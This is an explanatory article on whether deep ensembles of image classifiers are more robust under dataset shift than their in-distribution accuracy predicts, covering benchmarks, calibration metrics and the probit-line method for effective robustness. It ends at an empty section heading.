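# Deep ensembles under dataset shift: are they more robust than their in-distribution accuracy predicts?

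## What deep ensembles, dataset shift and effective robustness are

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks trained separately on the same data. The averaged prediction is usually more accurate than that of any single network of the same kind. Ensembles also have a reputation for performing well under dataset shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) did much to establish that reputation with a large comparison in which ensembles were the most accurate method on corrupted images.

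Deep ensembles' reputation for robustness is hard to assess because they are also better on ordinary data. In an invented example, a single image classifier correctly labels 92% of ordinary test images and 78% of the same images with blur or noise added. An ensemble of five such classifiers scores 94% and 81%, a gain of 2 points on ordinary images and 3 on corrupted ones. The extra point on corrupted images could be robustness that averaging provides specifically under shift. Alternatively, any classifier that reaches 94% on ordinary images, such as a single larger network, might also reach about 81% on corrupted ones.

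The distinction matters in practice because an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to run as one of them. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) ask whether there is any reason to prefer an ensemble to a single network of similar accuracy.

### How a deep ensemble works

Teams had used groups of networks to win image-recognition contests for years before Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed them as a way to get trustworthy probabilities. Their paper, from DeepMind, appeared at the NIPS conference in 2017, and most later work follows its recipe:

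1. Choose one network architecture and make $M$ copies of it, each with its own random starting weights. The authors recommend $M = 5$ as a default.
2. Train every copy on the whole training set, shuffling the order of the examples separately for each. The copies exchange no information, so they can train in parallel.
3. For a new input $x$, run all $M$ networks and average the probabilities they assign to each class $y$:

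$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\theta_m}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta_m$ denotes the weights of the $m$-th network in the ensemble. Suppose three networks classify a photograph as either a cat or a dog, and assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.57, so the ensemble predicts "cat", whereas a majority vote would give "dog". The ensemble's prediction is also less confident than that of the most confident member, which assigned 0.9.

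Copies of one architecture trained on identical data disagree because training can end in many different places, and the random start and the order of the examples affect which one each network reaches. Older ensemble methods created variety by training each member on its own random resample of the data, a technique called bagging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples and deep networks do better with more data.

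In a same-architecture ensemble, the members differ only in random initialization and data order. A mixed ensemble combines networks that differ in architecture, training method or training data. An ensemble's diversity is how much its members' predictions differ on an input.

### Ordinary and shifted test data

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call test data in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from another. The term OOD is ambiguous in the wider literature. Ovadia and colleagues separate shifted inputs that still belong to one of the classes the network learned, such as a blurry image of a cat, from inputs that belong to none of them, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Inputs of the second kind have no correct label among the network's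 classes, so accuracy makes sense only for the first kind. Effective robustness therefore concerns shifted data with the same set of classes.

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on one of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. Researchers have built shifted test sets for both datasets in three main ways.

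The mildest kind of dataset shift comes from collecting the test set again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10.1 they drew 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the database behind CIFAR-10, and two graduate students took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNetV2 they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr and had crowdworkers select the pictures that showed the right object, as the makers of ImageNet had done. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues suspect that small differences in how people chose the images caused the drop. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set that differed only in how often crowdworkers had selected each picture. Average accuracy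 varied by 14 points between versions, although every version contained correctly labelled images from the same pool.

A second way is to keep the classes and change where the images come from. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, shrunk to the same size. The added pictures are noisier and less neatly centred, and the deer class includes a few cows and goats. CINIC-10's test set also contains CIFAR-10 images, some of them from the CIFAR-10 training set. This is a problem for measuring shift, because a network trained on CIFAR-10 has already been trained on some of the test images. Miller and colleagues avoid it by keeping only the 70,000 test images that come from ImageNet.

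The third way is to alter existing test images by algorithm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 corruptions covering noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression. They applied each at five severities to the ImageNet validation images, which gives the 75 test sets of ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, with 19 corruptions in the version that Miller and colleagues use. The severity scale lets an experimenter increase the shift step by step and measure how accuracy falls. But corrupted images may be a poor guide to shifts that arise naturally. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little,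 or not at all, to unmodified images from new sources.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the shift comes from real applications, including tumour detection on slides from a new hospital, animal recognition from new camera traps and land-use classification from later satellite images. Some test a model on domains absent from its training data, while others measure its performance on the subgroup where it does worst.

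### Measuring accuracy and confidence

A classifier assigns a probability to every class. The class with the highest probability is its prediction, and that highest probability is its confidence. Accuracy ignores the confidence and counts correct predictions:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{N}$$

A classifier that labels 87 of $N = 100$ images correctly has an accuracy of 0.87, whether it was sure of them or guessing.

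Two other scores grade the probabilities themselves, and for both lower is better. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and the ideal answer, which puts 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest:

$$B = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\right)^2$$

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class correct, $B = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14$. Abe and colleagues use this form. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues and Ovadia and colleagues divide the sum by the number of classes $K$, which gives 0.047 for the same prediction. Brier scores from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable, depending on which form each paper uses.

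The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability of the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p_y$$

NLL is 0.36 when a model gives the true class a probability of 0.7, and 4.61 when it gives a probability of 0.01. NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is at most 2 when it isn't divided by the number of classes. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the true probabilities.

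Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right. Among predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the predictions into bins $B_s$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

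Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. Then ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$. The root of the expected squared calibration error (rESCE) squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root afterwards:

$$\text{rESCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr)^2}$$

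On the same 100 predictions, rESCE is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.0025 + 0.4 \times 0.01} \approx 0.074$. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. It also links rESCE to the Brier score, because one term in the Brier score's decomposition is a squared calibration error.

Neither calibration measure shows whether a model can tell classes apart. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always predicts each class's overall frequency. With ten equally common classes, it would state 10% confidence every time and be right 10% of the time. Calibration figures should therefore be reported with accuracy or a proper scoring rule.

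Accuracy nearly always falls under dataset shift, but a model can stay calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount. If accuracy drops from 94% to 81% while average confidence stays at 94%, users can't tell from the confidence that the model has become less accurate.

### Three meanings of "robust"

People who call an ensemble more robust than a single network may mean only that its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is higher. Users often want to know this, but the comparison doesn't separate robustness to shift from general improvements that also raise accuracy on in-distribution data.

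Robustness can also mean a smaller drop in accuracy from ID to OOD data. Taori and colleagues show that a model with a smaller drop can still have lower OOD accuracy. For example, a model that scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones loses 5 points, while a model that scores 90% and 76% loses 14 points but is slightly more accurate under shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier found the same conflict in their corruption benchmark, where they reported both a network's error on corrupted images and the increase over its error on clean images. From AlexNet, an early deep network, to the later ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and error under corruption also fell. The increase in error caused by corruption did not shrink, and by their relative measure it got somewhat worse.

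Taori and colleagues proposed a stricter meaning, effective robustness: OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy predicts. The prediction comes from a baseline line $\beta$ that researchers fit to the accuracies of many single models, a collection they call a testbed. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\bigr)$$

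A model on the line has $\rho = 0$. The fits normally use a rescaled accuracy axis, but this example uses plain percentages for simplicity. Suppose the line for some shift is $\beta(x) = 1.5x - 60$, where $x$ is the ID accuracy in percent. The table applies it to the single network and the ensemble from the opening case, and to two more invented networks.

| Classifier | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop | OOD accuracy predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
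|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92 | 78 | 14 | 78 | 0 |
| Ensemble | 94 | 81 | 13 | 81 | 0 |
| Network A | 92 | 80 | 12 | 78 | +2 |
| Network B | 84 | 70 | 14 | 66 | +4 |

The ensemble has higher OOD accuracy than the single network and a smaller drop, but its effective robustness is zero. The drop is smaller because the line's slope is greater than 1. For a model on this line, the drop is $x - (1.5x - 60) = 60 - 0.5x$, so it shrinks by half a point for each additional point of ID accuracy. Any other model that reached 94% ID accuracy and stayed on the line, such as a wider or longer-trained network, would have the same drop.

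The predicted OOD gain depends on the slope of the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, which differs from shift to shift. In plain percentages, Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10.1 and 1.11 for ImageNetV2. A gain of 2 ID points predicts a gain of about 3.4 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 2.2 on ImageNetV2. An ensemble that improved by 2 points ID and 3 points OOD would fall 0.4 points short of the prediction on CIFAR-10.1 and beat it by 0.8 on ImageNetV2.

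Effective robustness cannot replace the plainer measures. Network B is 4 points above the line, further than any other model in the table, but it is still the worst choice for shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique brings to the model it starts from. In one of their tests, models had to classify the hardest frame in each short video clip. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for the ResNet-50 models among them, OOD accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than without that training.

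## What the corruption benchmarks found

The claim that deep ensembles are robust to dataset shift rests largely on a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. They tested seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network, on ordinary test data and then on increasingly shifted data, and concluded that deep ensembles seem to "be more robust to dataset shift". Ensembles were the most accurate method on corrupted images and had the lowest calibration error when the corruption was strong.

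### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They then ran the trained networks on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, covering 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Their ensembles had ten members. The main competitors were:

- **Temperature scaling**, which divides a network's raw class scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. The number comes from held-out ordinary data. It changes how confident the network is but never which class it predicts, so accuracy stays the same as without it.
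- **Dropout**, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at prediction time and averages the results of many such passes, 128 in this case.
- **Stochastic variational inference (SVI)**, which learns a probability distribution for the weights instead of single values, and averages predictions over samples from it. The team could not get it to work well on ImageNet.

Versions of dropout and SVI applied only to the network's last layer need less compute. On corrupted images, they did no better than a plain single network, or did worse.

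The accuracy results appear only as box plots, but an appendix lists the probability scores. Each number below is a quartile over the corrupted test sets. For example, a median Brier score of 0.299 means that the ensemble scored better than that on half of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, lower quartile / median / upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, lower quartile / median / upper quartile |
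|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| SVI | 0.363 | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | not reported | not reported |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.299 | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

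(These Brier scores are sums over the classes, although the paper's definition divides by the number of classes. With ten classes a divided score could not exceed 0.2.)

Ensembles had the best Brier score at every quartile on both datasets, but they led on calibration only in the harder cases. At the lower quartile, dropout had a smaller ECE than the ensemble on both datasets, and so did temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's ECE was 0.110 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.174 for dropout, and 0.053 on ImageNet, compared with 0.109. Temperature scaling did well under mild corruption and much worse under strong corruption, presumably because its correction was fitted to uncorrupted images.

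Ovadia and colleagues concluded from this that better accuracy and calibration on in-distribution test data usually don't lead to better calibration under shift. This conclusion concerns only calibration, so it leaves open whether accuracy under shift can be predicted from in-distribution accuracy, which is what matters for effective robustness.

In a test of ensembles with up to 50 networks, five networks gave most of the improvement in Brier score on blurred images, though scores kept improving as more were added.

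The ranking of methods was also less consistent on datasets other than CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that the team rotated and moved sideways, SVI was the least accurate method on ordinary test images but had the best Brier score under heavy shift, ahead of ensembles. So at least one method did much better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would suggest. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the team replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones, ensembles were best at ranking likely clicks and had the best Brier score at most levels of shift. Dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the labels were random. The ensemble's median ECE there was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097.

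### The double-width control

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one of them, so its advantage might come from size alone. To check, Ovadia and colleagues trained CIFAR networks with twice as many filters in each layer, with and without dropout. At medium to high shift, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the narrow ones. They took this as a sign that the ensembles' good calibration is not due simply to higher capacity.

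The wide network is a slightly uneven control for size, with about four times the weights of the original network, compared with ten times for the ensemble. Doubling the filters in every convolutional layer roughly quadruples the weights, because a layer's weight count grows with its own filter count multiplied by that of the layer before. The team ran this control only on CIFAR and tried only one extra width.

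The bigger difficulty is that equal size is not equal accuracy. A test of effective robustness needs a single network that matches the ensemble's accuracy on *ordinary* images. Was the wide network such a model? Neither the main text nor the appendix text nor the tables give its ordinary test accuracy, and the answer changes what the control means:

- If the wide networks were clearly better on ordinary images, then extra ID accuracy brought them nothing under strong corruption. That would be real evidence for ensembles, whose gains did carry over.
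- If the wide networks were no better on ordinary images either, then widening just failed to produce a better model. The control would then have nothing to say about what a better single model does under shift.

The restriction to "medium to high" shift weakly suggests that the wide networks may have had some advantage at low shift. For small ResNets on CIFAR, the control is evidence against the simplest size explanation. It doesn't settle whether ensembles are more robust than their ID accuracy predicts.

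### Accuracy by severity in newer models

More recent benchmarks give the accuracy figures that the 2019 tables lack, for much stronger networks. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a substitute for deep ensembles that needs less computation, but it includes a true deep ensemble as a baseline. The ensemble's three members are ViT-B/16 vision transformers, which cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and process them as a sequence. Each member was pretrained separately on ImageNet-21k, a set of 13 million images in about 19,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the members are as independent as the original recipe requires.

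The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are computed from the others.

| Test images | Single network | Deep ensemble of 3 | Gain in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uncorrupted | 80.67 | 82.19 | 1.52 | 7.9% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 70.44 | 73.11 | 2.67 | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 63.31 | 66.59 | 3.28 | 8.9% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 56.57 | 60.43 | 3.86 | 8.9% |
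| ImageNet-C, severity 4 | 45.10 | 49.50 | 4.40 | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 31.97 | 35.97 | 4.00 | 5.9% |

The ensemble's accuracy advantage over the single network grows from 1.5 points on clean images to over 4 on badly corrupted ones. But the ensemble removes about the same share of the single network's errors on clean and corrupted images, 8 or 9%, and a smaller share at the highest severity. The gap widens because there are more errors to remove when images are corrupted. The widening gap by itself is therefore weak evidence that averaging helps specifically under shift, and it may be exactly what the baseline line predicts from a 1.5-point gain in ID accuracy.

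In the same experiments, a single network got most of this gain without any averaging. Gabetni and colleagues removed a third of the attention heads (the parallel units that relate patches to each other) from one transformer and fine-tuned what was left. Its ID accuracy was 80.68%, almost the same as the unpruned network's 80.67%. At severity 5 it scored 34.92% against 31.97%, about three of the four points that the deep ensemble gained. The improvement probably comes from the fine-tuning recipe rather than the pruning. The pruned networks were fine-tuned with randomly chosen image distortions and softened labels, while the single network and the ensemble members saw only random crops and flips. Training on distorted images is known to improve accuracy on corrupted ones, though the experiments don't separate the effect of the recipe from that of pruning. An ensemble of three such pruned networks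 was less accurate than the deep ensemble on clean images (81.20%) and slightly more accurate at severities 4 and 5.

Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, ran a similar comparison with ensembles of four ViT-B/16 networks. All members start from the same publicly available pretrained network and train separately only during fine-tuning, so they are less independent than in the standard recipe. The results below are percentages averaged over three runs.

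| Test images | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uncorrupted | 82.12 | 83.67 | 4.11 | 1.34 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 73.82 | 76.10 | 4.20 | 1.47 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 62.66 | 66.02 | 6.03 | 1.77 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 39.87 | 43.90 | 9.57 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, uncorrupted | 92.77 | 93.12 | 4.23 | 2.86 |
| CIFAR-100-C, severity 1 | 86.58 | 87.39 | 8.17 | 5.37 |
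| CIFAR-100-C, severity 3 | 77.71 | 78.94 | 13.60 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | 61.34 | 62.82 | 23.63 | 17.06 |

On ImageNet the accuracy gain again starts at about 1.5 points and reaches 4. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble is only 0.35 points better on clean data and never more than 1.5 points better under corruption. This is roughly the expected pattern if gains under shift follow from gains on ordinary data, but two datasets are too few to fit a relationship.

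The ensemble's calibration looks more impressive than its accuracy. On ImageNet-C its ECE stays below 2% at every severity, while the single network's more than doubles. On CIFAR-100-C, however, the ensemble's ECE climbs to 17%, which is better than the single network's 24% but still too high to trust. The ensemble was also better calibrated on both datasets before corruption, so, as with accuracy, the question is whether its advantage under corruption is larger than its performance on clean data predicts.

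A deep ensemble is not always the best choice under corruption. Şuteu and Şerban also tested a LoRA ensemble, whose members share one frozen network and differ only in small trainable add-ons. It was 0.4 points less accurate than the deep ensemble on clean ImageNet, but more accurate on ImageNet-C at every severity, by 2.1 points at severity 5. On CIFAR-100-C, it was less accurate than the deep ensemble at every severity.

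### Averaging members that barely differ

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether averaging helps by itself or only when the members differ. BatchEnsemble is a smaller alternative to a deep ensemble in which all members share one set of weights, and each member rescales them with its own small set of multipliers. Four members need 11.2 million parameters in total, against 44.7 million for four separate networks. The team followed the 2019 protocol with a somewhat different network, an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They tested only the highest corruption severity and repeated everything with five random seeds.

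| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy, severity 5 | CIFAR-10-C ECE, severity 5 | Diversity, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.323 | none |
| Dropout, 4 passes | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble of 4 | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble of 4 | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |

The diversity column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagree, and the method performs like a single network on accuracy and calibration. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and predictions. Averaging four near-copies of a network does not help, so not every method called an ensemble has the benefit of ensembling.

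BatchEnsemble had looked better in its original paper, which used wider and deeper networks and trained them for longer. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to scale, and suspect that much of the reported gain came from this extra capacity rather than from ensembling. The 2019 control was meant to rule out the same explanation for deep ensembles.

The deep ensemble gains 1.1 points of accuracy over the single network on clean images and 1.7 points at severity 5, which is less than the ImageNet results might suggest. It removes 19% of the single network's errors on clean images but only 4% at severity 5. Dropout was 1.6 points less accurate than the ensemble on clean images but did as well under corruption, where the 0.3-point difference is within the margin of error. If any method in this table looks unusually robust for its in-distribution accuracy, it is dropout. The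 deep ensemble is still clearly ahead on calibration.

### The missing comparison

In all three newer studies, the deep ensemble was 0.35 to 1.55 points more accurate than its single-network baseline on uncorrupted images. None of the studies compares the ensemble's gain under corruption with the gain that its higher in-distribution accuracy predicts.

The two ImageNet studies allow a crude comparison between a deep ensemble and a single network with nearly the same clean accuracy. Gabetni and colleagues' ensemble reaches 82.19% on clean ImageNet, and Şuteu and Şerban's single network reaches 82.12%. Both are built on ViT-B/16. On ImageNet-C the single network is ahead at every severity, by 0.7 points at severity 1 and by 3.9 at severity 5. This doesn't show that ensembles are fragile, because the single network came from a checkpoint pretrained with stronger image augmentation, which probably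 helps on corrupted images, and the two teams may have processed the images differently. But a change in pretraining moved accuracy at severity 5 by about as much as averaging three networks did, so one baseline network can't reliably show how accurate models with 82% ID accuracy usually are on corrupted images. Estimating that takes many single models, trained in many ways and tested on the same corrupted images.

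## Fitting the line that predicts shifted accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, and Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models on several datasets. On most of the shifts they tried, out-of-distribution accuracy followed in-distribution accuracy closely enough that a line fitted to these single models can serve as a baseline for accuracy under shift.

### Five steps and a formula

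Testing a deep ensemble against the line works as follows:

1. Collect a testbed of single models that range from poor to very good. Varying the architecture, network size, training time and amount of training data produces the range. The ensemble itself stays out of the testbed.
2. Measure every model on the same ID test set and the same OOD test set. If the OOD set has only some of the classes, ID accuracy should cover only those classes too. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues compare it with ImageNet accuracy on those 113.
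3. Put both accuracies on the probit scale by applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution $\Phi$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.
4. Fit a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ through the transformed points:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

5. Measure the ensemble on both test sets. Use the line to predict its OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy, convert the prediction back to a percentage with $\Phi$, and subtract it from the OOD accuracy that the ensemble actually reached.

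The result is the ensemble's effective robustness. With the probit line as the baseline $\beta$, the formula for any model $f$ becomes

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) + b\bigr)$$

The subtraction is in ordinary percentage points.

### A worked example

Suppose the fitted line has a slope of 1.2 and an intercept of −1.0, a single network has 76% in-distribution accuracy, and an ensemble of such networks has 78%.

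| Model | ID accuracy | Probit of ID accuracy | 1.2 × probit − 1.0 | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76% | 0.706 | −0.152 | 43.9% |
| Ensemble | 78% | 0.772 | −0.073 | 47.1% |

The line predicts that 2 extra points on ordinary data bring 3.1 extra points under shift. If the ensemble scores 47.5% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is +0.4. It scores 3.6 points higher than a single network exactly on the line, and the line accounts for 3.1 of those points.

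The slope of 1.2 only partly explains why the gap widens. With a slope of 1 and the same intercept, the predictions are 38.45% and 40.99%, so the gap still grows from 2 points to about 2.5. A fixed step on the probit scale corresponds to more percentage points near 50% accuracy, where the normal curve is tallest, than near 77%. Any shift that lowers accuracy from the high 70s towards 50% will therefore widen the gap between two models, even if it has no other effect on them. (Once OOD accuracy falls below about 23%, the effect reverses and the gap is narrower than on ID data.) So at least some of the ensembles' growing lead on corrupted ImageNet images is what the line would predict for any two models with the same gap in ID accuracy.

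### The testbeds and how well the line fits

Taori and colleagues fit their line only to 78 "standard" models, which were trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special method for robustness. These range from AlexNet to the much later EfficientNet family. The researchers then compare their other models, such as those with extra training data or adversarial training, with this line.

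Miller and colleagues used a wider mix of models, including older methods such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which mostly fell on the same lines as the neural networks. The table shows some of the fits from both groups. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Study | Trained on | Shifted test set | Models in the fit | $R^2$ |
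|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 78 | 1.00 |
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNet | ObjectNet | 78 | 0.95 |
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNet | Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 78 | 0.95 |
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNet | Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 78 | 0.83 |
| Miller and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
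| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |

The weakest fit here is for YTBB-Robust, a fairly small test set of 2,530 images whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. For a few other shifts, such as tumour slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found no usable line.

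They also checked what moves a model along the line. On CIFAR-10.2, a second re-collection of CIFAR-10, they varied model size and other settings, tested networks after every epoch of training, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. These changes affected accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 each time. The line is therefore a demanding baseline for ensembles, because it already predicts the OOD gains from bigger networks, longer training and more data of the same kind.

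### Raw, probit or logit scale

Recht and colleagues fitted a line to raw accuracy percentages on CIFAR-10.1, with a slope of 1.69 and an intercept of −72.7. The line works as a summary of their models, which scored between 83% and 98% on the original test set, but it predicts a negative accuracy for any model below 43% on that test set.

The raw line can also underpredict shifted accuracy at the top of the range, where ensembles tend to be. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 98.4% on the original test set and 95.5% on CIFAR-10.1. The raw line predicts 93.6%, so the model appears to have an effective robustness of almost 2 points. A probit line fitted to just two weaker models (85.6% falling to 73.1%, and 93.0% falling to 84.9%) predicts 95.6% for the best one, and the apparent robustness disappears. The slope of that probit line is almost exactly 1, so most of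 the raw line's steepness on CIFAR-10.1 comes from the scale.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a straight probit line could arise. Each image $i$ has a difficulty $\tau_i$, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$ and gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau_i)$. Averaging over the images gives its accuracy on the whole test set:

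$$\text{acc}_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

The probit of accuracy is thus a linear function of skill. A second test set has its own mean and variance but the same classifiers, with the same skills. Eliminating $s_j$ from the two equations leaves a straight line between the two probit accuracies, with

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + 1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}}$$

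where 1 marks the original test set and 2 the shifted one. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, which is roughly the pattern on CIFAR-10.1. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation.

Miller and colleagues derive a similar line for linear classifiers that separate two classes whose examples form round Gaussian clouds. The probit of such a classifier's accuracy is a signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the clouds relative to their spread. A shift that multiplies the distance by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$ multiplies this ratio by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every linear classifier, so the probit accuracies before and after the shift lie on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the shift also moves the clouds in a random direction, the accuracies deviate from the line, but only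 slightly when there are many dimensions.

Fitting the line to raw percentages causes less error when the testbed covers a narrow range of accuracies. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, proved a limit on how far models can be from a straight line in raw accuracy. Their proof assumes that the shift isn't too large and that a better model gets right everything a worse one does, which is nearly true of ImageNet models. The limit grows with the accuracy difference between the best and worst models, so two straight pieces can fit a wide range better than one. With the values they measured for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the limit for models between 21% and 83% is about 11 points. The proof therefore explains why a rough line exists but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate to within a point, although the real models are much closer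 to the line than the limit requires.

Taori and colleagues used the logit scale, $\ln\bigl(x/(1-x)\bigr)$, because it gave them the best fits. It has nearly the same shape as the probit scale, and the choice seldom matters much over the range of the testbed, but it can matter for effects as small as those of ensembles. For example, a logit line that agrees with the probit line of the worked example at 60% and 76% ID accuracy predicts a shifted accuracy of 47.3% instead of 47.1% for the ensemble at 78%. This halves the ensemble's effective robustness from +0.4 to +0.2.

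### Which models belong in the testbed

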